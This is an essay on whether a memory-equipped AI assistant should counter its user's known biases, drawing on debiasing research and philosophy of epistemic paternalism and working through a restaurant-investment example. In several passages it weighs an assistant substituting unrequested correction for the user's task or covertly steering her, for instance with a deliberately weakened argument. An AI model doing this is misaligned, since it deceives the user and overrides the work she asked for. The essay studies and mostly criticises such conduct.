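# Personalized debiasing assistants: should an AI argue against its user's known biases?

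## What a personalized debiasing assistant is and when help becomes paternalism

A personalized debiasing assistant is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that uses what it has stored or inferred about a person to counter that person's biases. The person might tend to skip contrary evidence, hold on to losing investments or trust conspiracy theories. An assistant with a long record of someone's conversations can detect such a tendency and try to counter it in its next answer, even if the person hasn't asked it to. Whether it should is an ethical question, but much of the answer depends on how debiasing affects people, which psychologists had studied for decades before chatbots arrived.

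### Bias and debiasing

A bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose in a way that departs from a stated standard, such as accuracy or the person's own goals. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, take their standards from facts, rational behaviour, statistics and logic, and one of their examples is the habit of selling winning stocks too quickly and keeping losing ones too long. (Researchers who study prejudice use "bias" differently, for favouring one social group over another.)

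A tendency is not an error in itself, so anyone who calls it a bias must say what standard it violates. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) mention a driver who tends to choose the right-hand side of the road, which is a mistake only in places like England. They also describe Sam, who has spent a nonrefundable $200 on one programme and could switch to another with an expected future return $100 higher. If Sam stays because of the $200, Sam commits the sunk cost error, at least by the standard of maximizing expected value. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that staying might spare someone like Sam some mental discomfort, but they still count it as an error because past costs are irrelevant to a decision about future returns.

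Researchers have named more than 200 biases, but Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) point out that the same bias often has several names and that nobody has produced a proper scientific classification. Confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, probably matters most for an assistant.

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce the effect of a bias on a person's judgement or choice. Examples include a statistics course, a warning on a form and a friend who asks "are you sure?"

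### How an assistant comes to know a user's tendencies

A user model is what an assistant has stored or inferred about a person's beliefs, habits and tendencies. Some of it is facts the user has stated and the system has saved, such as that she is vegetarian or works nights. Some comes from past conversations, which the system can search for passages relevant to a new request. It then gives those passages to the language model along with the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT does both. It could already save individual facts, and in April 2025 OpenAI extended its memory to draw on a user's past chats more generally.

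An assistant mostly has to infer a user's tendencies from how they phrase their questions, since few people announce that they ignore contrary evidence. If someone keeps asking "why is it smart to rent" and never "is it smart to rent", a pattern may emerge over a hundred chats. But the pattern covers only what the person brought to the assistant, and a man who asks a chatbot for the arguments in favour may be getting the arguments against from his sister.

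Researchers had reasons to want such models before chatbots kept memories. In *Interactive Interventions to Mitigate Cognitive Bias*, Rieger (2022) studied confirmation bias in web search and argued that help against it would have to fit the user. How prone people are to the bias, and how they react to help, depends partly on the situation, such as how much they know about the topic, and partly on stable traits like "need for cognition", roughly a taste for thinking things through. Rieger's experiments gave only hints about how to tailor that help.

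### Debiasing people before chatbots

The simplest method is to warn people, but it has a poor record. In 1996 Wilson, Houston and colleagues asked 408 psychology students at the University of Virginia, all of whom knew little about the matter, to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most of them had first copied down a high, arbitrary ID number and judged whether the number of physicians was above or below it. Arbitrary numbers pull estimates towards themselves, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The researchers correctly warned some groups that a large number in their heads would push their answers up, and asked them not to let it. Groups that read this warning before making the comparison still gave average estimates of 487 to 539, against 219 among students who had seen no number. Another group, warned only after making an estimate, revised its answers down from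 an average of 745, but not far enough. In a smaller study by the same team, offering a dinner for two for the most accurate answer did not change the anchoring effect.

On a scale where 5 meant "no effect", the students rated the number's influence on their own answers at 5.23 and its influence on other people's at 5.53. The warnings had done more to persuade them that people in general fall for anchors than that they had just done so themselves. This suggests that feedback about a person's own errors might succeed where general advice fails, and a user model would make such feedback possible.

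Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that misinformation has less effect on people who are warned that what they are about to read may mislead them, and that people are better at judging whether a claim is true when reminded to think about accuracy. But these warnings concern outside material, and it is easier to be suspicious of a headline than of one's own habits. Learning about biases can also do harm. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, describes people whose knowledge of biases gave them more ways to dismiss any argument they disliked, though he bases this on personal observation rather than an experiment.

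Giving people something specific to do works better. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. In an earlier version of the experiment, people on both sides had become more convinced of their existing views. Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, describes what happened when the team added instructions. Participants told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, showed the same bias as in the earlier version. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study as highly if its results had come out the other way. These participants stopped favouring the studies they agreed with, and their views did not become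 more extreme.

Stafford concludes that people had wanted to be fair all along but had lacked a method. That may be too optimistic as a general rule, but the method has held up. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review decades of debiasing work and report that considering the opposite has also reduced overconfidence, anchoring and hindsight bias (the feeling of having known it all along). They also report that a closely related method, in which people consider any alternative explanation, had no effect when people found the alternative implausible. They add that researchers disagree about why considering the opposite works. On some accounts, people simply split the difference between two possibilities, or become less sure and drift to the middle, which makes them less extreme but not always more accurate. In at least one set of experiments,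 though, people guessing quantities such as the weight of a grand piano came closer when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them.

Training takes longer and can do more. Morewedge and colleagues gave people either a 30-minute video or an hour-long computer game about the same three biases. In the first of two experiments, which 243 people completed, players searched for a missing neighbour and had to make judgements on thin evidence. After each level, they learned how biased their judgements were and got some practice. Scores on a test of bias fell by 46% right after the game and were still 35% lower two months later, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. A second experiment, with 238 people and three other biases, found a smaller gap. Scores fell by 32% right after the game and 26% right after the video, and were still 24% and 19% lower three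 months later.

Morewedge and colleagues think personal feedback contributed to the game's lead over the video, which would support the case for a personalized assistant. But the game also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic that the video left out, and neither experiment had an untrained group for comparison. People who had watched the video were better than players at recognizing and naming the biases immediately afterwards, yet they committed them more. Being able to name a bias is evidently not enough to avoid it, so an assistant that tells its user "this is confirmation bias" may achieve very little.

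One obvious worry about training is that its effects may not carry over outside the laboratory. Sellier et al. (2019) gave one of the games to students in three professional graduate programmes, either before or after they completed an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. According to the abstract, reprinted in Bownds (2019), *training to reduce cognitive biases*, there were 290 students, and those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. Bishop and colleagues compared a semester-long critical thinking class with other philosophy classes in a study of 397 undergraduates. The class reduced four of the five biases it targeted, including the sunk cost bias, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in this field, and the gains lasted at least 16 months.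 It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due.

An assistant could copy their teaching method. Students started with easy cases, in which nearly everyone applies the right rule, and committed themselves to that rule. They then worked on harder cases for the rest of the term, and when they failed to apply the rule, the teacher gently reminded them that they had agreed to it.

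These results deserve some caution. Axt and To call the wider evidence on training equivocal, and one condition for success they cite from earlier work is that learners admit they need to learn. The people in these studies had joined an experiment or a course. None had come for help with a decision of their own and been given a lesson they hadn't asked for.

### Nudges, boosts and paternalism

Training of this kind is a boost, which is help that improves a person's own judgment and leaves the conclusion to them. A nudge changes how options or information are presented in order to steer choice without removing options. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of employees at a university, who were 36% more likely to get a flu shot if an email offered them an appointment they could cancel than if it offered a link to book one.

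The line between nudges and boosts is not sharp. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein distinguishes architectural nudges, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan, from educative ones, such as warnings and reminders, and concedes that many people find it hard to tell an educative nudge from a boost. Defenders of boosts reply that boosts are meant to improve general capacities, such as the ability to read statistics, which a person can use anywhere, while a product label informs only one purchase.

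Paternalism means interfering with or taking over someone's judgement for their own good without their consent. Sunstein defends nudges but accepts calling them paternalistic, since they may compensate for a bias in the person nudged. He asks that they leave people better off by their own standards. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, so that they end up with better beliefs. For example, a judge may keep misleading testimony from a jury so that the jurors reach a more accurate verdict. Philosophers disagree about what makes paternalism wrong when it is wrong, but an example can show where an assistant might become paternalistic.

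### The restaurant case

A woman's assistant has stored two years of her chats. She asked it for reasons to like a flat after she had signed the lease, arguments for a job she had already accepted, and good reviews of a car she had already bought. She never asked in these chats what might be wrong with her choice. Now she writes that she is going to put her savings into a restaurant a friend is opening, and she would like help writing the case for it. She says nothing about the restaurant's costs or what happens to her money if it closes.

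The assistant could respond in at least five ways:

1. Write the case.
2. Write the case and mention the evidence that is missing from it, such as projected costs and the terms on which she could get her money out.
3. Argue against the investment, perhaps citing her habit of looking only for support.
4. Steer her away without saying why, for instance by writing a deliberately lukewarm case or by bringing up savings accounts.
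5. Ask whether she would like a challenge to the plan.

Only the plain business case is exactly what she asked for. A sycophantic assistant, one that agrees with its user or flatters her at the expense of accuracy, would write the same thing, and nobody could tell from the text alone which kind of assistant wrote it. Arguing against the investment is unsolicited correction because it disputes a choice she has not asked anyone to assess. Mentioning the missing evidence is unasked too, but a decent accountant would do it for any client, and the assistant needs no user model to notice that a business case omits costs. The assistant is using the user model if it adds the remark for her but would have left it out for someone with a different record.

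If the assistant asks first, it challenges her only with her consent, but the question itself hints at its opinion. Axt and To note that default options may work partly because people read them as recommendations. Similarly, if the assistant has never offered to challenge a plan before, offering to challenge this one may tell her what it thinks of restaurants.

The responses also differ in how much she can see. She can see an argument against the investment and answer it or ignore it. Lukewarm prose works only as long as she believes it is the assistant's best work. A remark about missing costs falls between these, because she can read it but the assistant doesn't disclose that her old chats prompted it. Even an open intervention may work by bypassing thought. Rieger showed people twelve search results and hid the four that agreed with their existing view behind a warning label, which they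 could remove with one click. They opened those results less often, as Rieger had hoped. But hiding four results at random had the same effect, which suggests that people were skipping whatever took an extra click, regardless of the warning.

The assistant could try to change her conclusion, so that she keeps her money in the bank, or it could try to improve her reasoning. For the second aim, it could borrow the method of Lord and colleagues and ask whether her friend's sales forecast would look as careful to her if it had predicted a loss. She might answer honestly and invest anyway, and an assistant aiming at her reasoning would have to count that as a success. In practice the two aims overlap. A list of three pieces of missing evidence helps her reason, but a list of thirty amounts to telling her not to invest.

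Help is paternalistic only when it is meant to protect the user from herself, as in the woman's case so far. But suppose the savings also belong to her husband, or she plans to send the finished case to her brother so that he will invest too. Mentioning the missing costs would then protect someone else, and the objection that she is an adult who may take her own risks would be much weaker. The same issue arises when an AI argues against a conspiracy theory, since a false belief about vaccines can harm people who do not hold it.

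Where only her own money is at stake, covert steering is paternalism by any ordinary reading of the definition, because it takes a decision partly out of her hands, for her benefit, without her agreement. Writing the case as she asked is not paternalism. Arguing openly is harder to classify. She remains free to invest, so one can fairly say that it does not interfere at all. But the assistant has replaced the task she set with another, on the grounds that she cannot be relied on to look at the other side herself. If that counts as interfering with her inquiry, it is epistemic paternalism even when the argument is entirely true.

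## The case for correcting a user's known biases

Some philosophers accept that correcting people's biases is epistemic paternalism and defend it anyway. They argue that people do not see their own biases and so will not ask for help, which means others have to step in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a related view from behavioural economics and applies it to AI. None of them considers an assistant that has stored years of one person's chats, so their arguments must be extended somewhat to cover one.

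### Goldman and the jury

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced epistemic paternalism in 1991. He argued that someone who controls relevant evidence should not always share all of it with a person making a decision, even if the only aim is for her to get the answer right. This challenges the seemingly harmless principle that people should consider all the relevant evidence they can easily get. His main example was the courtroom, where judges keep hearsay, past crimes and testimony about character from jurors, even when it bears on the case. An old burglary conviction does make it somewhat more likely that the defendant committed this burglary. But if jurors treat it as near proof, they will reach the right verdict more often without it.

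On this view, the value of evidence depends on what its recipient will do with it. A person who predictably misjudges some kind of evidence may end up with truer beliefs if someone else controls how much of it they see. Goldman saw the same logic in blinded experiments, which keep scientists ignorant of facts that might sway them. Bernal and Axtell (2020) recount in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a collection of essays, that Goldman thought the legitimacy of such control depends on who exercises it and with what power, how far it extends, and what rights citizens have.

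An assistant that argues back gives its user evidence, whereas a judge withholds it from jurors. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, counts both as possible interference, since a doctor who insists on telling a patient what she did not want to know also interferes with her inquiry. Supplying evidence is easier to defend, because the patient can at least weigh what she hears. But the jury is a weak precedent because, as Bernal and Axtell point out, people who agree to serve as jurors accept that the court will keep some information from them, while a woman who asks a chatbot for help with a business case has not agreed to anything similar.

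### The bias blind spot

The fullest defence of epistemic paternalism is Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). It starts from a problem with offering people help, which is that they can see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids but tend not to see why they should do so themselves. The underlying tendency is to think we are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, who studies it, writes that people readily recognize bias in human judgement "except when that bias is their own". The Virginia students who thought an arbitrary number had influenced other people's estimates more than their own showed a mild form of it.

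If this is right, the people who most need help will tend to turn it down, because someone who thinks she is being fair has no reason to accept. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that others are sometimes justified in interfering without asking.

*Esoteric Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2019) draws on psychology to argue that most people would do better to treat good rules of thumb as binding. Much of the evidence concerns simple statistical rules, which use a few facts about a case to make a prediction. In nearly 100 comparative studies, such rules almost always matched or beat the judgement of clinicians. People still override them. Sometimes they should, since a rule that predicts how often a man goes to the cinema is no use in the week he breaks his leg. But people see far more of these exceptions than there are. The psychologists Sieck and Arkes traced this to people's overconfidence about when they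 can do better than the rule.

In another example, which needs no expertise, a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, in random order. Rats in similar experiments settle on choosing the more common option every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, trying to predict the reds as well. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

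Demanding feedback has reduced overconfidence somewhat, while rewarding people for accuracy or telling them to try harder does little. In this kind of feedback, people make a set of judgements and estimate how accurate they were. They then study graphs comparing their confidence with their results, and answer questions to check that they have understood the graphs. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that this can work outside the laboratory, partly because there is rarely any record of how someone's past judgements turned out.

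An assistant with a long memory could supply only part of that record, because people tell a chatbot about the car they are buying more often than they report three years later on how it runs. But the better the record gets, the weaker the case for interfering, since an assistant could offer the feedback to anyone who wants it. Ahlstrom-Vij would presumably reply that overconfident people will turn it down. The training studies can't settle this because all their participants had signed up.

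### When interference is justified

Ahlstrom-Vij defends interfering with people to improve their beliefs only when two conditions are met. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that the interference is very likely to leave everyone subject to it with better beliefs than the alternatives would. The alignment condition requires that the reasons for improving their beliefs do not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. An assistant would therefore need more than a hunch about its user, and it could not improve her accuracy by means that are wrong for other reasons.

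Philosophers who value autonomy may still object. Thomas Scanlon raised doubts of this kind before Goldman wrote. Bernal and Axtell report Ahlstrom-Vij's answer that these practices are meant to make it easier for people to form beliefs and desires in an informed way, so they often support independent judgement instead of suppressing it. That is plausible for a well-run trial, but less obvious for a conversation in which the user thought she was in charge of the topic.

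Bullock asks why better beliefs are worth interfering for at all. If they matter because they improve people's lives, a consistent paternalist must be willing to leave people in error, or even mislead them, whenever error would serve them better. For example, some research links an inflated opinion of oneself to higher self-esteem and more success. If true beliefs matter for their own sake, Bullock finds it implausible that this could justify overriding a competent adult.

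For an assistant, how serious this dilemma is depends on the subject. Accuracy and welfare mostly go together when someone's savings are at stake, but they may conflict when a widower remembers his marriage as happier than his old messages suggest. Ahlstrom-Vij can use the alignment condition to justify not correcting the widower, but only by admitting that accuracy isn't all that matters.

### Sunstein's choice engines

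Sunstein (2024) puts welfare first. In *Brave New World?*, he describes "choice engines", tools that use some information about a person to recommend what to choose. He is mainly interested in versions that use AI to counter ignorance and bias. He wants to reduce internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves. For example, a buyer imposes such a cost if she refuses to pay $800 more for a car that would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years, unless she has some other reason to prefer the cheaper car.

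A common cause is present bias, or giving the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. Sunstein cites a study of American car purchases in which buyers acted as if a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4% a year, were worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price. He also cites contrary research, in which buyers responded strongly to changes in petrol prices, and does not claim to have settled how large the mistake is.

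The argument for personalization comes from the failures of interventions that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it, who may just feel sad and ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. Average behaviour can therefore improve while welfare falls, if the people who change did not need to and the rest feel worse.

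A choice engine could direct help to those who need it. Sunstein thinks it would also protect freedom of choice, because a personalized recommendation, unlike a ban or a mandate, can suit each person's needs and leave every option open. A car buyer who tells the engine they care about legroom would get a different list from one who cares about fuel. The engine might rank a few cars as good, better and best, or show one as "Best For You" and the others on request.

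Some choice engines would be less gentle. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require several clicks before someone could pick a retirement plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would block the plan. Sunstein accepts that mandates can be justified when people are badly damaging their own futures, but he wants a strong presumption in favour of choice. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he distinguishes "libertarian paternalists", who favour nudges, from those who would use the same findings to justify bans.

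Sunstein's main examples involve people who ask a choice engine for a recommendation. Someone who asks which car to buy has invited an opinion. An assistant that interrupts another task to give one is closer to the "are you sure?" screen, and Sunstein's own evidence gives reason for caution about that screen. By his standard, an unwanted correction that leaves the user ashamed and her decision unchanged is a loss.

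Sunstein concedes other dangers. An engine that knows only someone's age and income may give the same crude advice to everyone of that age and income. Language models share some human biases and may have new ones. Most seriously, a company could use what it knows of people's biases to exploit them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques, such as showing buyers a far more expensive car first, along with some remarks about ethics. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) acknowledge that greater personalization is largely responsible for both the benefits and the harms. Sunstein proposes regulation, including rules against deception and manipulation.

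### The objection that it would work

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, restates the case in terms of autonomy and dignity. John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that individuals know their own circumstances better than officials do. Sunstein argues that a choice engine can help people with what they don't know and still leave the decision to them.

Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, replies that "the Choice Engine's greatest danger is that it works". McCord reads Mill as caring less about who has the best information than about how choosing affects the person who chooses. In Mill's view, judgement develops through use, like a muscle. A woman who accepts an excellent recommendation for a car gets a better car but no practice in weighing one thing against another. Doing this once hardly matters, but after ten years of accepting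 recommendations, she may no longer be able to judge when to reject one, even though she still has every option.

McCord also asks who decides what the woman would choose if she were well informed and unbiased. In practice, the engine or its designers decide, and each recommendation she accepts shapes what she wants next. Eventually she and the engine agree, and nobody can tell whether it has learned her values or she has adopted the engine's. Out of habit, she would also defer to a manipulative engine as readily as to an honest one. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats the nudge programme as a small-scale version of the problems of relying on AI agents.

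A defender of choice engines could answer that nobody exercises judgement on everything, and that someone who lets software choose her refrigerator has more time to think about her job. That seems right for refrigerators, but McCord is worried about a system that also covers insurance, medical treatment and careers. McCord's objection also applies more to rankings, which can replace the user's thinking, than to counterarguments, which require her to think unless she just gives in to them. It is therefore a reason to prefer an assistant that argues over one that recommends.

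### Nudges as reasons

Critics often say that nudges bypass people's reasoning. A default savings rate works because people leave it alone, which looks more like exploiting inertia than persuading anyone. The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees, arguing that people read a default as a recommendation, so following it is rational, especially when they are tired or know little about the subject.

Levy applies this to an experiment with lung specialists. Asked about a patient, 54% said they would order a CT scan. Others read that a colleague had ordered the scan but that it hadn't been done yet, and only 29% of these cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs, so it was reasonable to give it weight. On this account, a well-designed nudge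 gives people a good reason in a form they can use, and withholding it may undermine their autonomy more than offering it would.

This supports the case for an assistant that brings up the other side at a well-chosen moment, but it does not excuse every nudge. Levy accepts that nudges can subvert autonomy by giving people bad reasons, as a lie does. A default that a company sets to increase its fees, for example, is a recommendation nobody should trust.

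One objection is that Levy's argument would justify too much. If a nudge is acceptable because it engages a mental process that responds to reasons, then some drugs or other brain interventions might be acceptable too, even without consent. Most people would still want to be asked. Few defenders of nudges would accept such interventions, but rejecting them means admitting that consent matters even when an influence leaves someone's rationality intact. That would bring back the question Levy's argument seemed to remove, because the woman with the restaurant plan has not consented either. The philosopher George Tsai goes further, objecting that even an open argument can be paternalistic.

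### Harm to other people

Correcting a user's bias is not paternalistic when the aim is to protect someone else. Mill's harm principle, which forbids coercing adults for their own good, permits coercion to prevent harm to others. An assistant that only argues needs much less justification than a law does.

Many familiar examples of paternalism also protect other people. Seat belts protect the people who wear them, but as Pritchard (2013) notes, a back-seat passenger without one can injure whoever is sitting in front. Similarly, Pritchard explains in *Law* that some rules of evidence make it harder for juries to reach the correct verdict, and that society accepts them to protect innocent defendants. Bullock also suggests that the main reason for keeping information from jurors may be justice rather than the quality of their beliefs. Goldman's best-known example, the jury, therefore gives less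 support than it seems to for correcting people for their own sake. It better supports correcting them when their mistakes will harm someone else.

Sunstein allows for such costs, which economists call externalities. A choice engine could add the damage from each car's carbon emissions to its price, at, say, $100 a ton, and show the buyer her ranking of cars with and without that addition. She could then see how much of the advice was for her benefit and how much was for everyone else's. A debiasing assistant could likewise tell its user whom its advice is meant to protect.

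False beliefs about health are a harder case. Aird's *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* discusses proposals to counter Covid conspiracy theories, which hampered public health measures, by censoring them and denying their promoters a platform. Arguing with a believer is far milder than either, and it may work, since conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories in experiments. Someone who opposes all paternalism could therefore support an assistant that disputes a father's false belief about his child's vaccine, even though he only asked for help wording a letter to the school.

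Almost any belief can affect somebody, so the argument would justify constant correction unless it set some threshold of likely harm. It also makes little use of the user model. If the woman's brother may invest too, he needs to know about the missing costs whether or not she habitually ignores them. Her record is relevant only because it helps predict whether she will tell him herself.

### What this permits in the restaurant case

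Suppose again that only her own savings are at risk. Writing the case and mentioning the missing evidence fits the position best. It is very likely to leave her better informed, takes her a few seconds to read and rules out none of her options. It doesn't depend on her seeing her own bias, and even if the assistant has misread her, it can be confident that projected costs matter to a restaurant.

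The position also permits an open argument against the investment, but the burden-of-proof condition limits what the assistant may say. The assistant has no figures for the restaurant, so it can show that she has looked at only one side, but not that investing would be a mistake. Her old chats are weaker evidence of a bias than they seem, and may not show one at all, because she asked about the flat, the job and the car after she had committed herself, when finding faults would have done her little good. Citing the habit would be honest about why the assistant is arguing, but if Ahlstrom-Vij is right about the blind spot, she will probably deny having the habit.

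The assistant may also ask the user whether she wants a challenge. Sunstein should approve of this, because it leaves her in control. But if Ahlstrom-Vij is right, the people who most need the challenge will often say no, so a defender of unsolicited correction would not want the assistant to rely on asking alone.

The philosophers argue only that interference is sometimes justified, so writing the plain case is allowed. But her savings are at stake and one more sentence could help her, so they would consider it a poor choice.

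Epistemic paternalism means acting without consulting the person, but its defenders' arguments do not permit all covert steering. Mentioning savings accounts could pass as a nudge of the kind Levy defends, if she can recognize it as a suggestion. A deliberately lukewarm case could not, because she would take it for the best case anyone could make and draw a false conclusion about the restaurant's prospects. That fails Ahlstrom-Vij's test of better beliefs, gives her what Levy would call a bad reason, and is the sort of deception Sunstein wants the law to prevent.

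## The case against correction the user did not ask for

John Stuart Mill's principle against coercing adults for their own good, which Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*, rules out only compulsion. Cholbi (2016) points out that Mill approved of remonstrating with people, reasoning with them, and persuading or entreating them, so anyone who objects to unsolicited correction has to answer his view. Mill may have cared about people's liberty to act as they wish, or he may have wanted others to influence them only through reasons, but open argument is acceptable on either reading. If an assistant argues against a woman's plan to invest in a restaurant, it gives her only reasons, and she can still invest.

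Several philosophers nevertheless think that an argument can wrong the person who hears it, even if every statement in it is true.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

The debate starts from George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). On Tsai's account, one person (A) treats another (B) paternalistically by offering her reasons if three things hold together:

1. A acts because he distrusts B's capacity to gather and weigh evidence on her own in a way that serves her well-being.
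2. A conveys this distrust to B, directly or indirectly.
3. A intrudes on B's deliberation and so prevents her from engaging with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be her own.

Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) quotes Tsai's main example. Several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes have accepted Claire, who has a month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he gives her income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about what each profession is like for women. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law and is not open to changing his mind.

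All of this material may be accurate, and Claire can still choose philosophy. Tsai objects partly to the timing. By not waiting even a day, Peter shows Claire that he doesn't expect her to find such material herself or make good use of it. And because he acts first, she has not fully worked out her decision for herself, whatever she decides. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, borrow Tsai's comparison to a teacher with an opinion about a philosophical idea, who does well to keep quiet at first so that the student can think about it alone.

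The intrusion is the hardest part of the case to accept, because Claire could put the papers in a drawer. But early information is hard to set aside, as the Virginia experiment with arbitrary numbers showed. Unlike those numbers, salary tables are relevant to a choice of career, so Claire is not wrong to let them influence her. They may still lead her to treat the choice as one about money before she has asked herself what she wants.

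Tsai distinguishes distrust of a person's judgement about what is good for her from distrust of her will to act on it. When an assistant reminds someone to save, after she has said she wants to, the reminder implies distrust only of her will. She would probably find it harder to hear an assistant counter her confirmation bias, because that implies distrust of her judgement.

### What Tsai's critics dispute

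In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, Davis (2017) agrees that giving someone reasons can be wrong but rejects Tsai's explanation. Tsai thinks Peter undermines the value of Claire's life, which depends partly on her making her own decisions. Davis thinks such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If Davis is right, it matters a good deal whether Claire would have liked to hear from her father that evening.

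Davis's account counts less strongly against an assistant than Tsai's does, because people sometimes welcome advice they didn't ask for. People who want help with a draft seldom say whether they also want criticism, and many are glad to get it. A user model might help the assistant judge when to offer it. If the woman has thanked the assistant for past objections, it has some reason to think she would accept another, but it has no excuse for raising one if she has told it to stop.

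Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the case cannot show that anything is wrong with rational persuasion done properly. Galley makes a similar objection in more detail, arguing that Peter grates because he presents so much evidence, is so certain and refuses to listen, and that he could have given Claire reasons without doing any of this. If he had mentioned one article she might have missed, and been willing to hear her answer, few people would object. Galley adds that all persuasion involves a little distrust, since there is no point in offering reasons to someone who has already considered them properly.

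These replies work for ordinary advice, but not for every debiasing assistant. When a developer instructs a chatbot to talk people out of a belief, the conclusion is as fixed as Peter's. The chatbot will answer the user's objections, but nothing she says is supposed to change its goal. An assistant that drops its argument as soon as she seems annoyed is no better, because it is responding to her mood rather than her reasons.

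Mitchell and Douglas avoid the dispute about ideals by using a modest definition. A rationally persuades B if A gets B to adopt an attitude solely by giving her reasons for it, B adopts it because she recognizes those reasons, and A intends all of this. Peter could meet that definition and still behave badly. Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make any influence wrong unless something outweighs them. The influence may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone with no standing to exert it.

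Standing is the most relevant of these to an assistant. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, Bertha has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy and is unsure whether to end it. Alice, an acquaintance, has good reasons for one of the options and offers them unasked, but it isn't her place to press them on Bertha. A close friend might be entitled to, partly because she knows what Bertha values and what mistakes she tends to make. Alice can also speak too early, before Bertha has had time to think, or too late, when Bertha has made up her mind and an argument may only make her doubt herself. Mitchell and Douglas think speaking too late can be more insulting, since it implies that Bertha has already chosen badly.

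True reasons can also mislead if someone selects them carefully. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion but hides a fact because she expects the listener to give it too much weight. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it usually wrongs the listener, who assumes he is hearing all the relevant facts. A debiasing assistant could easily do the same. To counter the woman's habit of seizing on good news, it might leave out that her friend already runs a profitable café, which would make its own argument one-sided too.

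Breakey would not object if the user had good reason to expect an incomplete case, so the assistant could tell her that it is giving only the arguments against her view. It may also leave out minor points to save space, as long as the aim isn't to control what she concludes.

### Taking over and giving up

Seana Shiffrin's 2000 definition of paternalism, which Cornell (2015) reproduces in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, is about substituting one's own judgement for another person's. A's behaviour toward B is paternalist when A aims to affect B or something within B's legitimate control, and puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's because A thinks A's own is likely to be better in some respect. The behaviour must concern B's interests or other matters that are properly B's, but it need not be for B's good. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a man is asking a question at a talk when an excited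 colleague interrupts and puts his point more eloquently. She takes over something that was his, even though she is trying to improve the question rather than his life.

The example resembles an assistant answering a request for a business case with a critique. But another of Shiffrin's examples favours open argument. In it, A refuses to help B with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on others too much and would benefit from working alone. She is being paternalist if she simply refuses, but not if she tells him her reasons and persuades him to do it himself, because he has then used his own judgement. On this view, an assistant that quietly holds back its help treats the user worse than one that argues with them.

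Galley builds on Shiffrin to argue that silence can be paternalistic too. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who believes the government has falsified vaccine science. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he decides that she is incapable of weighing it. Galley thinks David has insulted Rebecca by treating her as a lost cause when he is willing to offer his arguments to an audience of academics.

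Galley defends a duty to persuade only on moral and political questions, and allows exceptions, such as when David just wants to drink his coffee in peace. Still, the case is a problem for the view that an assistant can avoid disrespect by keeping quiet. If an assistant has a record of a user ignoring contrary evidence, it could argue with her more, but it could just as easily stop mentioning such evidence because she never listens, which looks more polite but gives up on her.

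### Reasons and causes

Galley draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 distinction between two ways of regarding other people. We can treat someone as a participant, whose views we answer and whose conduct can make us grateful or angry. Or we can take what Strawson called the objective attitude, where we see her words and actions as the product of causes and think about how to manage her. David takes the objective attitude toward Rebecca when he treats her belief as a symptom.

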